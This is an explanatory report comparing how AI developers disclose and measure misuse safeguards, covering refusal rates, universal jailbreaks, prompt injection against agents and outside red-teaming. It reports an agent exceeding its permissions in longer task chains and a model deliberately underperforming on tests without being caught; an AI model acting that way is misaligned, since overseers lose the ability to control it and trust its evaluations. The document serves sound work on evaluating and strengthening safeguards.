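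This was a substantial slowdown, but some work on Astra continued throughout August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the word used in the framework is "halt." On August 18, OpenAI said that some training and evaluation of the model already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other activities remained paused.

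OpenAI has two plausible defenses. The rule requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it, so an internal document could be enough. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt did not apply while it thought only that Astra might be Critical. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until shortly before September 1, and its new requirements were in place by the time it did.

OpenAI's earlier decisions make the second defense less convincing. The company had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure they had reached that level. Its framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when the company forecasts that a model will become Critical. If the same caution applied to the duty to halt, OpenAI needed a Critical standard on August 7 to continue developing Astra at all.

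The public record therefore shows a partial pause and no Critical standard published in advance. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its rule, because they don't know what the company had specified internally or when. A company that sets its standard while building the safeguards can adjust the standard to match whatever it achieves. If OpenAI had published its standard earlier, outsiders could have checked that this had not happened.

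### The findings that followed Astra

OpenAI used almost the same sentence about sufficiency for two more launches. On September 22, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it rated High in both cybersecurity and biology. On September 29, it launched dots, agents built on Astra that run continuously and can act without a new request. Both times, the company said an internal Safeguards Report had informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination.

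OpenAI reused the safeguards from the corresponding GPT-5.6 models for Sol and Luna, which depended on showing that neither new model was Critical. On a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5% and Luna never. OpenAI also found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in its cyber tests overall. The gap between Sol and Astra gives OpenAI a good reason to apply weaker requirements to Sol, but the argument would fail if someone found a way to get much more hacking ability out of Sol.

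For dots, OpenAI had to show that Astra's safeguards would still work when the model ran for long periods. It compared how well they worked in dots and in Codex, its coding product. They blocked 92% of exploit development and simulated attacks in both products. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. The safeguards therefore worked about equally well in both, but they let through at least one in eight high-risk cases. OpenAI did not say how much harm those cases could have caused.

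OpenAI did find a problem with unauthorized actions in longer use. It gave dots a series of related tasks and checked whether the agent respected changes in what it had permission to do. The agent went moderately beyond its permission in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but people may give these agents far more than a dozen tasks in a row.

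OpenAI most clearly explained why it accepted a risk when it discussed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an agent reads. Its testers had found weaknesses in dots, and the company was still addressing some of them at launch. It judged release appropriate because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. Readers can see from this which risk OpenAI accepted and why, even if they disagree. OpenAI did not give a similarly specific explanation for the jailbreaks that might remain in Astra's cyber safeguards, where the possible harm is much greater.

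## What do Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers report?

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, keeps its full argument for a model's safeguards internal. In 2025, it named the safeguards on its most capable models but didn't publish how well they worked. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 has a chapter on tests of its safeguards. In 2025, by contrast, xAI published a numerical pass mark and very good scores but little about what it had tested.

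### What Google DeepMind requires at a critical capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels. Each level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale." The company sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels to get some warning before its next full assessment. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this lets the company track some risks earlier.

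When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind staff develop and test safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case. An internal governance body must then accept that risk before the company releases the model externally.

Google DeepMind doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis." OpenAI requires its staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, even if it never publishes it, but Google DeepMind has no such step. Google DeepMind describes its governance in a single paragraph, which doesn't name the body that accepts the risk.

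If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind can count that as a reason to accept the risk of releasing its own. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it lowers its requirements because of a competitor, but Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent rule. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had influenced a decision about Gemini.

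Google DeepMind also doesn't promise in the framework to publish a safety case or a residual risk assessment. It says it aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This provision doesn't apply if the company believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk, which is when an outsider would want to check them.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: safeguards without figures

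Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the first Gemini model for which the company could not rule out the critical level for weapons. Eight internal and seven external experts examined what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage of an attack. They estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some stages, which was one of the main reasons Google DeepMind decided the model had reached the alert threshold.

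In response, Google DeepMind used unspecified "interventions" to prevent dangerous answers and limited how fast people could send requests. An automated system reviewed conversations afterward and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, who could have accounts disabled. Red teams tested these safeguards with attacks that included universal jailbreaks. The company concluded, "based on an internal safety case," that the safeguards addressed the risks it had identified, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed that case before launch.

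The company named its safeguards and declared them adequate, but it published no measurements of them. Readers can't tell how many dangerous requests got through, how many jailbreaks the red teams found or how long they spent looking. The card does report some safety results, including a 16.3-point improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in an automated test of content rules. Those rules cover matters such as hate speech and harassment, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop someone from using the model to build a weapon.

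Like Anthropic three months earlier, Google DeepMind relied on weapons projects taking a long time, which gives the company more chances to notice an attacker. Anthropic also published an estimate of how well its defenses would hold over that time, but Google DeepMind did not.

### Gemini 3 Pro: back to arguing that the model can't do it

For its next major model, Google DeepMind published its argument for release in a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), alongside the model card. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it promised more information than in earlier cards, mentioning training data, distribution and intended uses.

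Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level and judged it acceptable to release for that reason. It also revised its view of Deep Think, an older model, saying later analysis had confirmed that it had not reached the critical level for weapons either. Google DeepMind returned to arguing that its models lacked dangerous abilities while other developers were giving up that argument.

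Part of the change came from a new threshold. In August 2025, a model would reach the critical level if it helped someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. By November, a model would reach it if its help would lead to additional expected harm at a severe scale in certain reference scenarios. Google DeepMind called the new version better calibrated to real-world harm. Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold for weapons, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one.

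Google DeepMind also had new evidence. Experts who tried to extract help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved them time and that its answers often lacked usable detail. An outside evaluator reached a similar conclusion about chemical and biological risks. The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, although that trial used an earlier Gemini model. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have passed the test under the old definition, because the company didn't publish results under both the old definition and the new one.

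In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, nearly double the number its predecessors had solved, which put it over the alert threshold. It then failed to complete any of 13 new simulated attacks from start to finish. Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was still below the critical level.

It kept safeguards in place for both hacking and weapons as a precaution, and judged that the cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk," but again gave no figures to support this. It wrote that its guardrails "may include" query filters and additional training, so readers can't tell which of them protected the model. It stated more clearly what the safeguards should stop. The model should not give concrete help with an attack, but it may give abstract or generic answers, or information easily found in a textbook. Outsiders can use this rule to judge whether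 a particular answer is a failure.

The report also describes tests by outsiders, mostly of the model's capabilities. In one, evaluators used about 75,000 prompts to see whether the model would help malicious users with extremism or harm to democracy. Google DeepMind said the rate of overtly harmful responses was "low" but didn't publish the figure.

### Gemini 4 Argon: a chapter on safeguards

By August 2026, Google was acknowledging weaknesses in its defenses more openly. In the "Known Limitations" section of *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model card for a smaller model, Google DeepMind wrote that it was working to improve resistance to jailbreaks. It also said it had recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations, but did not specify what had been weak. It referred readers to the previous version's card for more on the model's limitations.

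On September 30, Google announced that it would withhold its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Vetted cyber defenders got the model first, without its cyber guardrails, and developers, businesses and consumers were to follow (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Google DeepMind's framework allows small private releases like this even without a full capability assessment, if the governance body accepts the risk.

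Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse is about eight pages long, whereas the company covered the subject in about a page for Gemini 3 Pro. The chapter discusses coverage and resistance to jailbreaks separately, which is useful because a filter can catch every plainly worded request and still fail when someone disguises one. The company also explains how it rates the severity of a jailbreak, and reports on cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm.

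The safeguards chapter ends with its own conclusion about the safeguards. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind had based its conclusion about release on the model's abilities. However, the safeguards chapter has no separate section on outside tests, because Google DeepMind places its sections on independent testing under the capability assessments.

### xAI's pass mark

xAI, now part of SpaceX, set the kind of numerical standard that the larger developers avoid. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, it said that it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also set a limit for loss of control, under which a model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

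A published pass mark gives outsiders something to check, but these limits are lenient. A model could answer 49 of 1,000 dangerous questions, or lie 49% of the time, and still pass. The refusal limit also counts all these questions equally, although an answer about a crucial step in making a weapon would matter far more than one about a minor detail.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) presents safeguards as part of a commitment to reduce the risks of pushing the frontier. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default, and 1% of them when testers used a jailbreak. It also said it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse, but not how they worked or how often they failed. It made a similarly unsupported claim about security, saying that its measures could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical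 information about its models.

In 2025, an independent reviewer of AI companies' safety claims reported that the model did not refuse direct requests about synthesizing sarin, a nerve agent. This is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate close to 100%, since a filter against chemical weapons should presumably catch such requests.

xAI may have made its safeguards narrow on purpose. General information about sarin has been public for decades, and a company might reasonably concentrate on the details that an attacker would struggle to find elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't try to hide the chemical formula, and Google DeepMind lets Gemini give textbook answers. A filter that ignores easily available chemistry could still work well against biological weapons, which xAI might consider the greater danger. The reviewer's observation also doesn't establish how often the model would answer such requests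 or whether its answers would have helped anyone.

But if, as this defense implies, direct questions about making sarin are not restricted requests, a score of 0% from xAI covers much less than most readers would assume. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described some of what they allow. Until xAI does the same, outsiders can't tell a deliberate exception from a failure.

Later cards cover more risks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to refuse requests that would make weapons easier to develop, and reports that xAI ran all its tests on a nearly final version. By April 2026, xAI was using a newer Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, and the model's dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation.

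### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta reports the risk before and after safeguards. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta wrote that it could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology when it tested the model without safeguards. With safeguards in place, it rated the residual risk as "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. This shows readers that Meta's decision depended on its safeguards, which is less obvious when a company only calls a model acceptable for release.

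Meta also publishes refusal scores. On severe cyber misuse, the five sets of results in its comparison range from 94.9 to 99.6 out of 100. When all scores are this high, the test can identify a badly trained model, but it doesn't show which of the others would withstand a skilled attacker. Meta's risk rating applies to Muse Spark Contemplating as a chat interface within its Meta AI product. The rating would not support releasing the model for anyone to download, as Meta did with its earlier Llama models.

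METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published safety policies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Both introduced their frameworks in February 2025 and promised to apply safeguards before deploying a model with certain dangerous abilities. To judge whether they kept that promise, outsiders need evidence about each model as well as the policy. Amazon's newest frontier model, Ergo, would need a different kind of evidence because anyone can download its weights.

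### Models that anyone can download

The models Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) have downloadable weights. Like someone who has stolen a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans, and can train away its refusals. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards."

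Developers can publish classifiers alongside their models, as Google does with ShieldGemma. These help a business that wants to protect its customers, but they don't restrain an attacker. Safeguards can also work well on a version of an open model that the developer hosts, but a good refusal score for that version is weak evidence about the risk from downloaded copies.

The developer can still argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm, even after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. It trained a version of the larger model to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. This is a much better test than measuring refusals, because it assumes that the attacker has already removed them. But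 attackers may later find better training methods than the developer tried, and by then it is too late to withdraw the model.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Google DeepMind listed training data filtering among the general safety measures for Deep Think. Unlike a classifier, filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the model. But a user who has documents containing the missing information can give them to the model or train it on them, so filtering works best against people who don't already have that information.

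Developers can also defend a release while accepting that the model might be dangerous. They can say that similar models are already available and that their own adds little risk, or that the benefits of an open release outweigh the harm. Google DeepMind, which releases the open Gemma models, allows for both arguments in its framework. If it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks, it can waive its recommended protection against theft. It would still have to judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, even though the released model would lack most of the safeguards it uses for Gemini.

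The comparison with other models can become circular, because each open model makes the next one look less dangerous. The total risk could grow with every release, even if each developer correctly finds that its own model adds little.

### How the disclosures compare

The table covers the Google and xAI releases whose safeguards are discussed above.

| Release | Threshold reached | Safeguards named | Efficacy figures given | Outside test reported |
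|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert thresholds for weapons and cyber; critical level for weapons not ruled out at launch | Interventions against dangerous answers, rate limits, monitoring, bans | None for the weapons safeguards | Yes, of capabilities |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert threshold for cyber; no critical level | Query filters and training, described as measures that "may" apply | None for the weapons and cyber safeguards | Yes, mostly of capabilities; one test of harmful responses, with no rate given |
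| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Assessed against critical levels for weapons, cyber and manipulation | Training, real-time safeguards, monitoring, account enforcement, trusted access | Separate tests of coverage and jailbreak resistance | Yes, in the capability assessments |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | Dangerous biology abilities considered possible | Safety training, system prompt, filters | 0% of harmful requests answered, or 1% with a jailbreak; none for the filters | No results published at the time |

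## What do published figures on jailbreak resistance show?

Most figures that developers publish about their safeguards against misuse concern jailbreaks. The most common is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. An attacker cares more about how long it takes to get a useful answer and whether the same method will work on the next question. Some other published measures come closer to measuring these things, though each leaves something out.

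### Refusal rates

Developers can easily measure refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts and run the same prompts on every new model. But the result depends heavily on where the prompts came from. GPT-5.6 Sol's safety score of 0.943 on severe biology requests came from a mixture of synthetic, red-team and real-use prompts. When OpenAI tested the model on severe biology jailbreaks, it refused only 10.3%. Attacker models had written those jailbreaks on OpenAI's instructions to defeat its earlier models, so the second test mostly contains the kind of prompt that such models get wrong.

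A high refusal rate can also come from a model that refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Companies don't agree on what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one, because the method only bypassed the model's own refusals. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. OpenAI's refusal tests, however, count bypassed refusals as failures. So one company could report no jailbreaks and another an 8.5% failure rate even if their products were equally safe.

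### Astra's 91.5%

On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. But they only account for the limited number of prompts, probably a few hundred judging by their width, and real attackers may write quite different prompts.

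The comparison also somewhat favors Astra. The attacker models were trained against earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. A new model could score better just because its weaknesses are different.

As a precaution against this kind of error, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. If Astra had only memorized the attacks it trained on, it should have done badly on that half. OpenAI's table combines the two halves, but even if every failure came from the half with the new attacker, Astra still refused about 83% of those prompts.

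This test, OpenAI's multi-attempt test, and the biology test on which Sol scored 0.943 all ran without production safeguards, and only the red-teaming covered the complete system.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Astra, the chance over ten attempts is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The table adds a classifier with invented catch rates.

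| System | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals only | 41% | Over 99% |
| Astra, refusals only | 8.5% | 59% |
| Astra, plus a classifier that catches 90% of what gets through | 0.85% | 8% |
| Astra, plus a classifier that catches 50% of what gets through | 4.25% | 35% |

Given the confidence interval alone, the 59% figure could be anywhere between 44% and 71%. More attempts would also undo much of the classifier's benefit. With the 90% classifier in place, an attacker who tried 100 times instead of ten would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

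Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success over ten attempts could be lower or higher than 59%. If the same prompt always gets the same response, sending it ten times works no better than sending it once, and the chance stays at 8.5%. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the chance could be well above 59%. Account bans lower the chance by ending the attempts early.

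OpenAI's multi-attempt test measures repeated attacks directly, so it doesn't need to assume that attempts are independent. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plotted the results against the budget and found that Astra did better than earlier models. The attackers were held out of training and quite different from those used in it, so this test is better evidence than the fixed set that Astra's robustness extends to new attacks. It doesn't cover attackers who are more inventive than OpenAI's automated ones or who make more attempts than the largest budget allows.

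Layers of protection are not independent either. A classifier might catch 90% of all dangerous answers but only 50% of those that come from successful jailbreaks, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the classifier. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters. OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal does not switch them off. Even so, separate systems can miss the same attacks, and the only way to find out whether they do is to attack them together.

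The share of all malicious requests to Astra that succeed could be far lower than 8.5%. Most people who ask for something harmful probably don't use a jailbreak that an AI system has optimized against earlier models, and in the product they also face the classifiers. A determined attacker with a better method than any in the test could succeed more often than 8.5% of the time.

### Misses and false alarms

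A classifier's recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Either is easy to improve by worsening the other, so one figure means little without the other. The biosecurity group SecureBio measured both for Astra's safeguards as a whole. According to OpenAI, the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and allowed 99% of the harmless ones.

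Harmful requests are rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, most blocked requests would be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million biology questions are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, the safeguards would block 83 of the harmful questions and about 47,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 500 blocked questions would be harmful, so a single block would be very weak grounds for banning an account.

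*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then gets answers only to requests in this margin, and so obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions.

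After Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, Fable 5 handed questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed before or after the change. Users can see false alarms for themselves, but they have no similar way to measure misses, because a fair test would need a large set of dangerous questions and someone qualified to grade the answers.

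### Hours, dollars and bounties

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is closer to what an attacker cares about. The hours a red team spends finding one give a rough estimate of the effort needed to break the system, but if the team finds none, the hours only put a lower limit on that effort. For example, red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's 2025 prototype without finding one. If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, this result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one discovery every 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people who each spent ten hours on the released product could find about ten.

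The average time taken to find a jailbreak can also mislead, because the fastest attacker matters most. Once that person shares a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it without having to find their own.

The nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Unlike developers' own scores, these estimates come from the same attacks on every model. They ranged from $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Sol looked weak when OpenAI tested it without its safeguards, but with them it was one of the two strongest systems FAR.AI tested, so a bare model's refusal rate can understate how well the full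 system resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls its results a floor on what attackers can do, since a skilled attacker could do better than its tools.

Bounties bring in people the developer would not have hired, but the results depend on the prize and the rules. Someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to use it, sell it or keep quiet. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave points out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover it. A low number of reports could therefore mean that the safeguards are strong or that researchers are afraid to test them or report what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has direct experience of the problem and a stake in how companies solve it.

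### Time to fix a known hole

On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. This is a rare public example of a fix reported with its date, success rate and a drawback.

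A repair time starts when the developer learns of a problem, which attackers may have known about for months. The 99% figure also applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how the new classifier handles variations. The Fable 5 case was unusual because the government had intervened and Anthropic had taken the model offline. Ordinary reports get less attention. Gleave writes that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious a finding is, decide their own timetable and don't guarantee they will act.

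### How bad is a successful jailbreak?

All these measures need a rule for what counts as a success. A jailbreak that gets a model to find a software flaw any scanner could find is much less serious than one that produces a working attack on a power grid, but a simple success rate counts them equally.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners. The scale runs from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers can raise a score that seems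 too low, but they can't lower one.

Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

With a scale like this, companies could report the number of jailbreaks at each level. So far they have mostly reported that none of the worst kind were found. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but the model could still have any number at the level below. The outside firms that attacked Astra found none that met OpenAI's own severity criteria. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system, which would at least make such statements comparable.

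### From test results to an estimate of risk

None of these figures shows by itself whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers decide this in five steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then lists the safeguards, including those that stop people from getting access at all and those that keep the protections working over time. Next it gathers evidence, and has third parties either collect some of it or assess it. It then plans regular reassessments, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

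OpenAI's public account of Astra covers the second and third steps well. It is weaker on the first, because it doesn't specify the attackers' resources, and on the fourth, because it gives no schedule for the continued testing OpenAI promises. The last step took place inside the company.

The AI Security Institute's steps don't specify what score is good enough. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies the main remaining problem as developers' need to know which measurements to take and what thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. It points to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, as one possible answer.

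One method uses red-teaming to estimate how long the safeguards would delay an attacker. Answers can earn partial credit, depending on how helpful they are compared with an unprotected model's. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the total.

The developer then estimates the yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who attempt the project each year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards change p(t). Suppose a project needs r requests and an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day. Reaching a given chance of success takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent evading the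 safeguards. Subtracting the harm expected with no AI model at all gives the harm that the protected model adds.

Astra's refusal rate isn't enough to estimate E(r), because the developer also needs to know how long attempts take and how often a successful method works again. In an invented example where attempts are independent and take ten minutes each, an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt needs about 12 attempts, or two hours, for each answer. A weapons project with 60 requests would take an extra 118 hours, or about three working weeks. With the 90% classifier, it would take nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months, and many people would presumably give up. But if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, almost all of that delay disappears after the first answer.

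Clymer and colleagues also consider safeguards that fail after release, using an example in which the developer keeps red-teaming the product and must fix any dangerous weakness, or restrict access, within a month. To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A repair time can therefore be judged against the time attackers need. Eighteen days would be easily fast enough in that simulation, but far too slow if an attacker could do the damage in a weekend.

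### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious weakness is the inputs, several of which are expert estimates. If experts disagree tenfold about the number of attempts and tenfold about the damage, the risk estimate varies a hundredfold before anyone has tested a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that this is usually better than no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs, because without them a single risk estimate would be harder to challenge than a plain statement of opinion and not much better founded.

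Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false. The model assumes that AI changes only time, and that people facing safeguards ask for the same help in the same order as they otherwise would. An attacker might instead skip the questions that the AI refuses and find those answers elsewhere. Developers can correct for this with pessimistic assumptions, but if they do so at every step, they may restrict AI models that are safe enough.

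The calculation also covers only lone novices. To apply the result to the whole model, the developer has to show that no other route adds serious risk, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment for that. Showing this would be very difficult for a model like Astra, which could also help well-resourced hackers.

Another assumption of the safety case, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, has weakened since 2025. Clymer and colleagues expected this to hold because a model would have little motive to help novices cause harm, and because models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably. The first reason may still hold. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

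The method works worst when an attacker needs only a few requests to cause harm. In the invented example above, the refusals would add two hours to the time someone needed to get a single working exploit, and the classifier would increase the delay to about 20 hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question. These threats include the kind of cyberattack for which OpenAI most needed to show that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

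## What have outside testers found when they attacked the safeguards?

By late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every AI system whose safeguards it had tested. In 2026, four private organizations attacked Astra's safeguards on OpenAI's behalf and found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. Astra's safeguards may well be stronger than earlier ones, but the results also depend on what access the testers had and who decided what counted as a serious failure.

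### Who the testers are and what access they get

UK AISI, a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary and aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers improve their security, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as covering evaluations before release and other research. These arrangements are also voluntary.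 By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Developers also bring in private testers. OpenAI didn't name the four organizations that searched for jailbreaks in Astra, but it named others that ran separate tests, including SecureBio and Gray Swan. Gray Swan specializes in attacks on AI agents. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research that CAISI and AISI did with Gray Swan from a public attack competition.

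Government testers often get far more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off account bans so that the testers could keep working.

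Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI similar help, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers could attack an unprotected model first and then work up to a fully protected one while watching the classifiers' scores. Anthropic also showed them its safeguards reports and a list of known vulnerabilities.

This access lets testers find weaknesses quickly, so an outsider with the same skills would probably need longer. But testers have limited time and a limited set of questions. A criminal group or a foreign government could keep trying for months after release.

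### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would try again.

AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitors and others about configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced the rules and how it trained its classifiers.

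According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while AISI was developing them. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag anyone developing such an attack, who would eventually be banned. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, so the exercise couldn't show whether a ban would have come before the attacker succeeded.

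CAISI examined a different danger, in which an attacker takes over someone else's ChatGPT agent. After the agent was released, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. It first thought an attacker couldn't use them, but then developed a complete attack that worked about half the time. The attack would have let someone control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

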